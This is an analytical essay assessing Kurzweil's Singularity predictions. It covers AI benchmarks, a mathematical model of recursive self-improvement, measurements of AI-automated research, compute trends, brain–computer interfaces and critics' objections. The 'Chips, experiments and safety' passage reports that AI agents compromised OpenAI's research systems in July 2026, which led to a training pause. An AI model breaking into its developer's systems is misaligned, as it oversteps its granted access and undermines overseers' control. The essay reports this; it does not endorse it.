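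Driving also doesn't require handling objects, one of the hardest physical skills. A household robot has to handle things that bend, slip and break, in rooms that differ from one home to the next. Anthropic reports that its latest models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but household robots have no public record comparable to the half a million rides a week that driverless cars provide. Moravec's paradox therefore still seems to hold for handling objects, although it looks increasingly wrong about visual perception.

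Clumsy hands do not stop a machine from doing purely intellectual work, as the results in mathematics show.

### Kurzweil's three deficits

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil named three abilities that AI still lacked: memory for context, common sense and social understanding. AI has improved at all three, by different amounts.

**Memory for context** means keeping track of how the ideas in a long conversation or document fit together. Machines have largely overcome this weakness within a single project. Anthropic reports that its newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check every step. The proof is very long, and a checker rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones, so the model could not have finished if it kept losing track of earlier steps.

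Time horizons provide little evidence about memory over months. AI agents have worked between eight and nine times as fast as people on tasks that both could do. At that speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in about three hours. A new employee spends months learning which customers are difficult and why the last plan failed. Models can keep notes on such things, but none of the tests described here measures whether notes can adequately replace this learning.

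**Common sense**, as Kurzweil uses the term, is the ability to imagine a situation and foresee what would follow. Matching professional forecasters would be very hard without some of it, but a driver with common sense does not try to get around a police roadblock. Machines now have a good deal of common sense but still fail to apply it in situations that most people would find simple, and users have trouble predicting which ones.

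**Social understanding** includes noticing irony and working out what another person thinks or feels. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators asked about opinions, emotions, humour or personal experiences in half of the games, and most still took GPT-4.5 for the human when it played its character. This is good evidence that a model can handle a five-minute text conversation with a stranger. The experiment did not test tone of voice, facial expression or anything that depends on knowing a person for years. Even the bet with Kapor would test only two hours with a stranger.

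### Which human, and which work

Whether machines have reached human level in December 2026 depends on what the phrase means:

| Meaning of "human-level" | Reached? |
|---|---|
| Seems human in a five-minute typed chat | Yes, in 2025 |
| Seems human to chosen judges over two hours | Not yet demonstrated under the rules of the bet |
| Reasons better than an average person on most problems with checkable answers | Yes |
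| Finds proofs better than the best experts | Yes |
| Matches experts at judgement with no clear right answer | No, though newer models are closer |
| Does a professional's work reliably on any project at a computer | No; the best model fails 59% of the freelance projects |
| Learns a job over months as an employee does | Not shown |
| Does physical work as well as people | In ordinary driving, but not in general |

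The best models now seem to fit Chalmers's first stage, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, if intelligence means solving clearly defined problems. An average person could not prove a new theorem, match a professional forecaster or complete two in five freelance projects across many fields. But nobody has shown that a model can learn a job well enough to keep it for a year, which an average person can do and most employers want.

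Machines are therefore still some way from meeting the broader standard of doing all the intellectual work that humans do. They are now better than experts at finding proofs but still worse than ordinary freelancers at finishing a project. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines being able to design better machines. That work combines coding and mathematics, where machines are strongest, with choosing what to try next, where they are still weaker than people.

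## Whether the steps after human level are easier

Human-level machine intelligence is the hardest step only if the later steps are easier. A machine that does AI research as well as people could help build a better one, which would get more research done. That doesn't guarantee a long series of improvements, because the remaining ones may take more research to find. Whether the later steps are easier depends on which effect is larger.

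### A model of self-improvement

Let I be a machine's ability to do AI research. A simple model makes the growth rate of I proportional to a power of I:

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

Here t is time, c is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and k measures how strongly ability speeds up its own growth. Each doubling of ability takes 2¹⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. The table is based on the assumptions that the first doubling takes a year and that a machine with twice the ability does twice as much research per year.

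| k | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 times as much | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| ½ | 2.8 times as much | 1.4 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 10 years |
| 1½ | 1.4 times as much | 0.7 times as long | 3.3 years |
| 2 | The same | Half as long | Just under 2 years |

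Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand. If k is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k equals 1, growth is exponential. If k is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, if k = 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take ½ year, ¼ year and so on, so ability would become infinite after two years. No physical machine can do that, so in practice a k above 1 means that growth speeds up until something outside the model stops it.

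In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter reproduces a well-known argument of this kind, which he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Computing speed doubles every two years. Once human-level AIs do the research, it doubles every two years of their time, and each doubling makes them think twice as fast. The next doublings therefore take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. This is the case k = 2, and it assumes that thinking is the only part of research that takes time, although a chip factory, for example, doesn't run twice as fast when the chip's designer thinks twice as fast.

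Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made k the central question, though not in this notation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what returns a mind gets from using its gains in intelligence to become more intelligent still. He took human evolution as a sign that the returns do not shrink sharply, since natural selection kept favouring larger brains in our ancestors despite their drawbacks. This is some evidence about the benefits of larger brains, but weaker evidence about research, where somebody has to find each improvement and the easy ones may be found first.

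The value of k also depends on how one measures ability. Toby Walsh (2016) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Hutter gives the opposite example. A chess program's playing strength I climbs steadily towards a perfect score of 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same strength goes to infinity, although the program's play hardly changes near the end. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore means little unless it uses a unit that matters outside the model, such as the amount of research done per year.

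### Tipping points, speed and kinds of intelligence

Walsh did not doubt that machines would surpass people, and in 2016 he expected it within 30 or 40 years. He doubted that runaway growth in machine intelligence would follow, partly because he saw no reason why it should start at the human level. Believers sometimes answer that humans are the only animals able to design a new intelligence. Walsh replied that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, that people are clever enough to build a machine that can start the runaway growth.

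He is right that nothing about the human brain makes it a natural threshold, but human level still matters because humans currently do the research. A machine that equals a good AI researcher can take over that person's work, and its owner can run thousands of copies. This should speed up research a good deal, whatever the value of k.

Another objection, which Walsh considers one of the strongest, is that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's intelligence at it. The neural networks of 2016 had become much better at recognising speech, but this did not improve their learning algorithm, which people still had to redesign. Similarly, people find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning.

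The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because nobody can edit their own neurons or test a change on a spare copy of their brain. The speech recognition example is also out of date, since AI systems in 2026 do work on training methods. But Walsh's distinction still holds, because a system can become much better at running experiments on learning algorithms without finding a much better algorithm.

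Walsh's argument from computational complexity is about what greater ability would achieve. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items. He grants that good approximations often get around this. Nobody knows whether designing intelligent machines is a problem of this type.

Hutter separates speed from intelligence. He imagines a simulated society whose computer runs faster and faster. If the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up equally, they notice nothing except that the outside world seems to slow down, and none of them becomes cleverer. Extra computing power improves decisions only if a program can use it. In a world that consisted entirely of noughts and crosses, more computing power would soon be useless, because a perfect strategy is easy to find. Hutter thinks intelligence in general may have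 an upper limit too, although he doubts that humans are close to it.

Speed could still change the world without any gain in the quality of thought. A society of ordinary researchers that did a century of work each year would transform technology, provided that it could run its experiments equally fast. Hutter's distinction counts against the idea that faster chips automatically produce better minds, but it doesn't rule out a Singularity made up of very fast minds of ordinary quality.

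Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*, argues in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that there is no single scale on which machines could pass people, because intelligence has many dimensions and every mind combines them differently. A calculator, for example, is already superhuman at arithmetic. On this view, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and engineers who improve one ability may have to give up some of another.

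AI research draws on several abilities, including programming, planning experiments and choosing problems. If machines improve quickly at programming but slowly at choosing problems, the slower ability will hold back the whole process. This is a problem for the usual reply to Kelly, which is that Good's explosion needs only one ability, AI research. Kelly's point therefore weakens predictions of a sudden explosion more than it weakens predictions of superhuman machines.

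### Four pathways beyond human level

Machines could pass people without redesigning themselves at all. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind that Hutter co-wrote, describe four pathways, which could operate at the same time:

- Developers scale up human-level systems with more computing power.
- Researchers find a new approach to AI that works better than the current one.
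- Large numbers of AI agents work together and become superintelligent as a group.
- AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further.

They define superintelligence more strictly than most writers do, requiring a system to surpass large organisations of people rather than just the best individuals.

Much of their case for continued progress comes from past trends. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about three times. Together these give

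1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which Genewein and colleagues round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Over ten years that would be a factor of ten billion. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the cost of a given piece of AI work to fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 a decade later.

These trends support the view that the second step would be fairly quick, and they don't depend on a feedback loop. The first human-level system might be extremely expensive to run, but a few years later its owners could afford vastly more copies of it. It is less certain that those copies would amount to superintelligence. Hutter wrote in 2012 that he saw no clear connection between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

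It is also unclear how much ability the extra computing power would add. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much effective compute as the last, a tenfold yearly increase in compute produces one step a year, with no acceleration. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same increase makes ability grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think the truth could be anywhere in between.

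Several bottlenecks could slow progress beyond human level. Developers may run out of good training data, although AI systems could generate more by practising in simulations and in the real world. Investors may not keep increasing their spending. Each more advanced system may need much more computing power, and tasks that still require people would delay everything that depends on them. Recursive improvement could in theory produce hyperbolic growth, but in natural systems such obstacles usually slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes vertical. Nobody knows at what point growth would slow in AI research.

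### What AI research by AI has shown so far

The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from companies that use AI to develop AI. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its unaided agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents were much better at some kinds of work than others. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

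These figures measure success only on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced, and that people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

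The work that people keep limits the total gain. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. To "lead" a task means to complete most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

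times as fast. METR looked at results instead. As The Rundown AI reports, it found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The two estimates are compatible, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. But METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

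Research that goes 1.9 times as fast is not yet a runaway, just as installing better machines makes a factory faster without making its output keep accelerating. Estimating k requires knowing how the pace of research changes as the models improve while the supply of chips and researchers stays the same. AI companies have not run that experiment, and their supply of chips has been growing quickly.

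*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, a part of research that coding tests leave out. Its eight tasks included selecting training data and training a language model. The model being tested chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate AI agent, kept the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

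The main measure is the compute multiplier, which shows how efficiently a model uses the chip compared with an expert. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

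In the same study, the quality of the models' final solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating, so the models' speed at reaching an expert's score improved much faster than their ability to beat it. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, but it matters because real research rarely comes with a clear score.

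Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI model classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions. It found none with a component that didn't already exist in the literature. The human experts' solutions had no new components either, so the tasks may not have required any.

Extra thinking seemed to help somewhat, which bears on Hutter's distinction between speed and intelligence. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its chip efficiency rose by an estimated 38 per cent, while the total cost of a run rose by 53 per cent. The estimate is so uncertain that there may have been no gain.

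TasteVal cannot show a runaway, because it tests finished models and does not record what made them better. The three-month doubling would look the same if people had made every improvement without help from AI. Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into an existing forecasting model, where it raised the probability of a runaway driven by better choice of experiments alone from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and that the results carry over from a single chip to the clusters on which companies train their best models.

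Choosing which problems to work on may be harder for machines than choosing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) gave six language models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because an excellent idea that no human group pursued would count as a miss. Even so, the result fits OpenAI's account of which work its researchers still do themselves.

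### Chips, experiments and safety

Even if machines took over all the thinking, AI research would still need experiments, and faster thinking would not shorten a month-long training run. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink, and expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Its researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than the year before.

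Better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips. On TasteVal's tasks, a judgement multiplier of 2.3 had the same effect as a chip 2.3 times as fast. A feedback loop in software alone is therefore possible in principle, as long as researchers can keep finding ways to learn more from each experiment. If they can't, progress would depend on building chip factories and power stations, which takes years.

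Companies may also slow down on purpose. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down part of its training infrastructure and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, which showed early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Computing power for models of that class fell by 59 per cent the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

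OpenAI says it will slow or stop the development or deployment of systems that it cannot make safe enough. Withholding a finished model from the public would probably slow the feedback loop less than pausing training would, because the company could still use the model for its own research. If the company also stopped using the model internally, that would be an example of the obstacle Chalmers thought most likely, a lack of will to continue.

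### Merging with machines

Kurzweil's Singularity also requires a link between the neocortex and the cloud, which he expects nanobots to provide in the 2030s. Existing brain–computer interfaces have a much more modest use, helping people with paralysis communicate and control devices.

The company Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The device's 1,024 electrodes pick up signals from a part of the brain that controls movement, and software uses them to move a cursor. That year, Nicholas Card and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* a 256-electrode implant for a man who had largely lost the ability to speak clearly. It turned his attempts at speech into text with about 97 per cent accuracy. The implant helped him enormously, but it restored an ability that most people already have.

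Kurzweil's link would also have to send information into the parts of the brain that deal with abstract thought. To add to somebody's reasoning, engineers would need to know which signals the brain would treat as a useful idea and which as noise. No existing implant does anything like this.

The human neocortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, about 16 million for every electrode in Neuralink's device. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2024, it would take 24 years to provide one per neuron. Kurzweil's plan might work with far fewer connections, but nobody knows how many it needs. Surgeons could hardly insert billions of wires without destroying the tissue, which explains why he relies on robots that travel through the blood. These robots would need a power supply, a way to send data through the skull and a way to avoid causing clots, and nobody has built one with all three.

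Kurzweil can answer that people will not have to solve these problems alone, because machines that surpass the best engineers will arrive first. This is a reasonable point about design but a less convincing one about testing, since a company that wants to know whether an implant is still safe after five years has to wait five years. Accurate simulations could replace some of the trials, but building them would require detailed data on living brains, which neuroscientists still lack. Genewein and colleagues take superintelligence seriously, but they say it would not necessarily be able to build all-purpose nanobots or upload human brains.

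Hutter concludes that merging brains with computers is viable only temporarily, until the interfaces fail or the extended person becomes "effectively virtual". A brain can absorb only so much, however good its connection to a computer, so he expects all further growth to happen in the artificial part and the biological part to eventually become superfluous. Kurzweil would probably accept much of this, because he too expects the nonbiological part to do most of the thinking. But merging would then keep people involved only if the mostly artificial mind was still the same person.

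No implant has yet made a healthy person better at reasoning. Merging people with machines also depends more than AI does on surgery, manufacturing and long medical trials, which greater intelligence can only partly speed up. It therefore looks harder than building human-level machines.

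## How critics judge the predicted dates

Kurzweil predicted human-level machines for 2029 based on when he expected both the hardware and the software to be ready, but he calculated his 2045 date for the Singularity from hardware alone.

### Where 2045 and 2029 come from

AI Impacts reconstructed the 2045 calculation from the 2005 book. It starts with the 10²⁶ computations per second of all human brains together. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. He also expected the world to spend at least $1 trillion a year on computers, which is a billion lots of $1,000. The computers built in a single year could then perform

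10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ computations per second,

a billion times as many as all human brains together.

By the same method, Kurzweil predicts that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, when the computing capacity produced in a year will roughly equal that of all human brains. He places the Singularity later, when a year's production will be a billion times the capacity of all human brains, because he thinks the earlier level would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

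AI Impacts sees no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion. If factories produced the equivalent of another human race every year, that alone might well transform the world. A billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. The choice has a large effect on the date, since a threshold of a thousand would put the Singularity in the second half of the 2030s at Kurzweil's own growth rates.

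The calculation also compares brains with the computers built in one year, when it should use all the computers in use. This mistake matters much less. If production doubles every year and a computer lasts four years, the total in use is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 1.875 times the latest year's production, so correcting the mistake would bring the predicted date forward by less than a year.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats computing power as if it were intelligence. Kurzweil argues that machines are more accurate than brains and can always run at full capacity, but AI Impacts replies that these advantages alone don't make machines better overall. Kevin Kelly, on his website The Technium, calls the comparison of neurons with transistors "very crude".

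The 2029 date involves less arithmetic. According to the website Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book, Kurzweil expected the computing power of a brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020. That left roughly ten years for neuroscientists to work out the brain's methods and for engineers to turn them into software. He had no measured rate of progress for software, so the 2029 date rests on his judgement that ten years would be enough.

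### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects computing to keep getting cheaper because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under this law, information technologies improve exponentially because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. He considers Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only one case of this, since computing was already getting cheaper before the transistor.

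In his 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings. His data end in 2023, so the doublings took 18 years, or 216 months:

216 ÷ 13.5 = 16 months for each doubling.

This agrees with the doubling time he gives elsewhere in the book. Honigmann, who reviewed the book for *The Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought 12 million computations per second in 2005 and 48 billion in 2024. That is only a 4,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every 18 or 19 months.

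Computing power per dollar is still growing far too slowly for the 2045 calculation. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* compares Kurzweil's forecast with his own later data. He forecast that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ computations per second in 2023, but it bought about 10¹⁴, roughly a hundredth of that. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045, computing power per dollar would have to double about every six and a half months.

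The table shows the results if the doubling time stays constant from 2023 and, as Kurzweil assumed, the world spends $1 trillion a year. Genewein and colleagues reported the slowest growth rate in the table, a factor of 1.5 a year.

| Doubling time | What $1,000 buys in 2045 (computations per second) | One year's production compared with all human brains | Year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
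| Kurzweil's 2005 forecast | 10²⁶ | 1 billion times | mid-2040s |
| 16 months | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 90 times | 2076 |
| 18 months | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 30 times | 2083 |
| 20.5 months | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 7 times | 2091 |

Letters from Prometheus likewise puts the 2045 figure at 10¹⁹ at most, and considers 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ much more likely. The lower range seems too pessimistic, since each doubling would have to take at least 40 months.

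The forecast went wrong because Kurzweil expected growth to speed up. In his 2006 article, he wrote that the processing capacity of machines was growing exponentially "with the rate itself increasing". He had some evidence for this, since artificial computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. Continuing that trend leads to 10³⁵ by the mid-2040s. But computing power per dollar has not followed that trend. According to figures in the 2024 book, it doubled about every 20 months between 1959 and 2005 and has doubled about every 16 months since. Kurzweil writes in that book that "we have kept on schedule". He is right that exponential growth has continued, but not at the rate his date required.

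The proposed mechanism, in which each advance makes the next one easier, also has a problem. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, describes a study by Stanford and MIT economists, who found that chip companies had to increase their research effort eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If the mechanism worked that way, the same effort should have been enough. The industry apparently kept Moore's law going by hiring more people to solve harder problems. AI that does research cheaply could extend the trend in the same way, by supplying more effort.

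Kurzweil also applies the law to technological progress in general. In 2006 he wrote that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, because ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the original rate add up to 20,460 years. But unlike the price of a computer, progress has no agreed unit, so nobody can measure whether technology as a whole was advancing twice as fast in 2010 as in 2000.

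### Modis on choosing milestones

Kurzweil's 2005 book plots major events in history, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet, to show that progress has been accelerating since long before computers. The gaps between the events get shorter and shorter. The data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil misused them.

Modis (2006) acknowledges in *The Singularity Myth* that the data were weak. He had collected fourteen lists of milestones, and only the astronomer Carl Sagan's covered the whole period with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list was Modis's own guesses, and one came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and presented the result as evidence from 15 independent sources.

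People also remember recent events in more detail, which can make the past look as if it accelerated. *Machines of Loving Grace* illustrates this with a game in which players name one real person from each century, going backwards from the present. Most people start to struggle around the seventeenth century, though plenty happened before then. The chapter also lists milestones that Kurzweil left out and that don't fit his curve, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, raises the same doubt about his own data. Someone had told him Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either.

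This is a convincing objection to the long historical curve, but it doesn't apply to the figures for the price of computing, because compiling them doesn't require deciding which prices were important enough to remember.

### Growth that levels off

Modis's main argument is that nothing grows exponentially for ever. He expects growth to follow a logistic curve, also called an S-curve, in which the growth rate depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. Its formula is

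X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time when growth reaches half the ceiling, and a sets the steepness. Rabbits in a fenced field follow such a curve. They multiply freely at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out. Early on, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. By the time the two differ by 15 per cent, growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling.

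He also objects to Kurzweil's "knee", the point where an exponential curve suddenly becomes steep. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year, so it has no such point. The apparent knee moves when the graph's vertical scale changes. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s.

Modis used his milestones to forecast new ones. He assumed they were all equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means a bigger change. He then fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the data. The exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078.

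Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, notes that none of the five predicted milestones had appeared and takes this as support for the S-curve. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. Neither curve predicted AI's arrival well, since it came 14 years after the exponential's date and ten years before the S-curve's.

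S-curves also have a practical weakness because it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data, as Modis's own forecasts show. He fitted one S-curve to the world's population in the twentieth century and expected it to level off at about nine billion. When he used data from the past 2,000 years, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion. In the same 2012 chapter, he predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world's people were online.

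Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that the limits of computing are too distant to matter. When one kind of hardware reaches its limit, he expects another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Tyler Emerson defended this view in a comment on *Singularity draft review* (2005), a blog post by the economist John Quiggin. He pointed out that exponential growth had continued for a century through five kinds of hardware. He also cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle perform about 10⁵⁰ computations per second. Modis answers that a series of small S-curves usually forms part of a larger one, which also levels off.

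Both men are partly right, since growth must end at some point and physics seems to allow much more of it first. But engineers may still be far from the limit of 10⁵⁰ in 2045, and the fact that a limit exists does not show that it is close. The measured doubling time is better evidence about the date than either argument.

### Quiggin on the demand for computing

Quiggin's own objection is economic. He noted in 2005 that a new American book could reach him over the internet in minutes or by post in six weeks, about as long as a steamship would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. Computing had improved enormously, but transport hardly at all. The effect of cheap computing on the whole economy therefore depends on how much of the economy can use it.

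He expresses this as the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant e and the price is P, people buy an amount proportional to 1/Pᵉ, so their spending is proportional to P × 1/Pᵉ. If the price falls a thousandfold, spending roughly quadruples with an elasticity of 1.2 but falls to roughly a quarter with an elasticity of 0.8.

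If the elasticity stays below one, computers mostly do what they already did, faster and almost for free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. If it stays above one, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, which then grows as fast as the computer industry. John Q gives the example of communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent around 1990, once people could send information digitally. He thought the elasticity was slightly above one in 2005. He was not convinced that the Singularity was near, but he would not rule out extremely rapid growth.

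The price elasticity of demand for computing makes little difference to Kurzweil's arithmetic. In his forecast, the price of computing falls a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, while yearly spending stays at about $1 trillion. With an elasticity of 0.8, spending would fall to about $16 billion, and each year's production would still have about 16 million times the computing capacity of all human brains. But an industry of that size would hardly transform the economy. Quiggin's argument is therefore a good reason not to measure how much the world has changed by counting computations.

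Quiggin (2026) jokes in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. He reissued the review in October 2026, so the joke, taken literally, means about 2046. That is a year after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity but 17 years after his date for human-level machines. The joke understates AI's progress in one respect, since machines are already better than the best human experts at finding mathematical proofs.

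A month later, Quiggin (2026) applied the argument to the AI boom in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. Superintelligent agents might take over the economy, or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unaffected. In the second case, investors in data centres would lose most of their money. Quiggin found this outcome "a bit more plausible" but thought nobody could tell for sure.

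### How earlier forecasts turned out

I. J. Good's predictions were too optimistic. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expected in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines would be built by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million. Three years later he moved the date to the end of the century, and that forecast failed too.

The period Vinge predicted, 2005 to 2030, has not ended. He knew that enthusiasts had a poor record, and quoted the writer Charles Platt's remark that for thirty years they had been promising such machines within the next thirty. Vinge gave exact dates so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline in the same way.

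Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If a single neuron did far more computing than most researchers believed, machines might never match the brain. Designing better chips would then become too complex to automate, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Hardware progress did not level off then. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants expected computers to equal the brain's raw power in ten to forty years (2002 to 2032), and they were right on the central estimates of the brain's computing power.

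Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reports that experts there disagreed, saying that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The claim that AI cannot make itself smarter is too sweeping, since AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, though nobody has shown the runaway self-improvement Good described.

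Kurzweil has made far more predictions than Good or Vinge. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he graded his own accuracy at 86 per cent in 2010, and that some independent estimates were much lower. Such grades can easily differ because predictions that something will be "commonplace" are vague. Graders must also decide whether to give credit for events that came a few years late, and whether an easy prediction counts as much as a surprising one.

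The subjects of his predictions are more informative than the overall score:

| What Kurzweil predicted | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | By 2000 | It happened in 1997 |
| Drones are commonplace in war | By 2009 | Correct |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain | About 2020 | In 2023 it bought about a hundredth of his figure |
| Medicine can return him to a biological age of 40 | By 2024 | Apparently not |
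| The main breakthroughs in nanotechnology | About 2025 | No nanobots exist |

This is a small selection, and a different one could make his record look better or worse. In these examples, he predicted the abilities of computers well, was too optimistic about their price, and did badly on medicine and nanotechnology. His record is therefore more encouraging for the 2029 date than for the 2045 date, which depends on tiny robots inside the brain.

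### Surveys and forecasting sites

Experts used to expect human-level machines much later than Kurzweil did. He cites a 2018 survey in which their combined forecast was around 2060. Other surveys show how much the answer depends on the year and the wording:

| Survey | Event | Median date for a 50 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
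| *Thousands of AI Authors*, survey of 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors*, survey of 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| *Thousands of AI Authors*, survey of 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years closer. ChatGPT became famous in that period, and it seems to have surprised researchers as much as everyone else.

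The gap between the predicted dates for tasks and occupations is even more striking. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the same group of researchers put the two events 69 years apart. Some may have thought customers would insist on a human nurse or priest, although the question was about what machines could do. Whatever the reason, the answers were too inconsistent for anyone to take a single year from them very seriously.

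Kurzweil writes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus was between the 2040s and the 2050s when he began drafting his 2024 book. By May 2022 it had reached 2029, and it later dipped as low as 2026, which he noted put him among the people with slow timelines. This shift is a success for Kurzweil, who had kept to 2029 since 1999, but it also shows how unstable the forecasts are. If new evidence can move a forecast by twenty years, the old forecast was not very reliable, and the new one may not be either.

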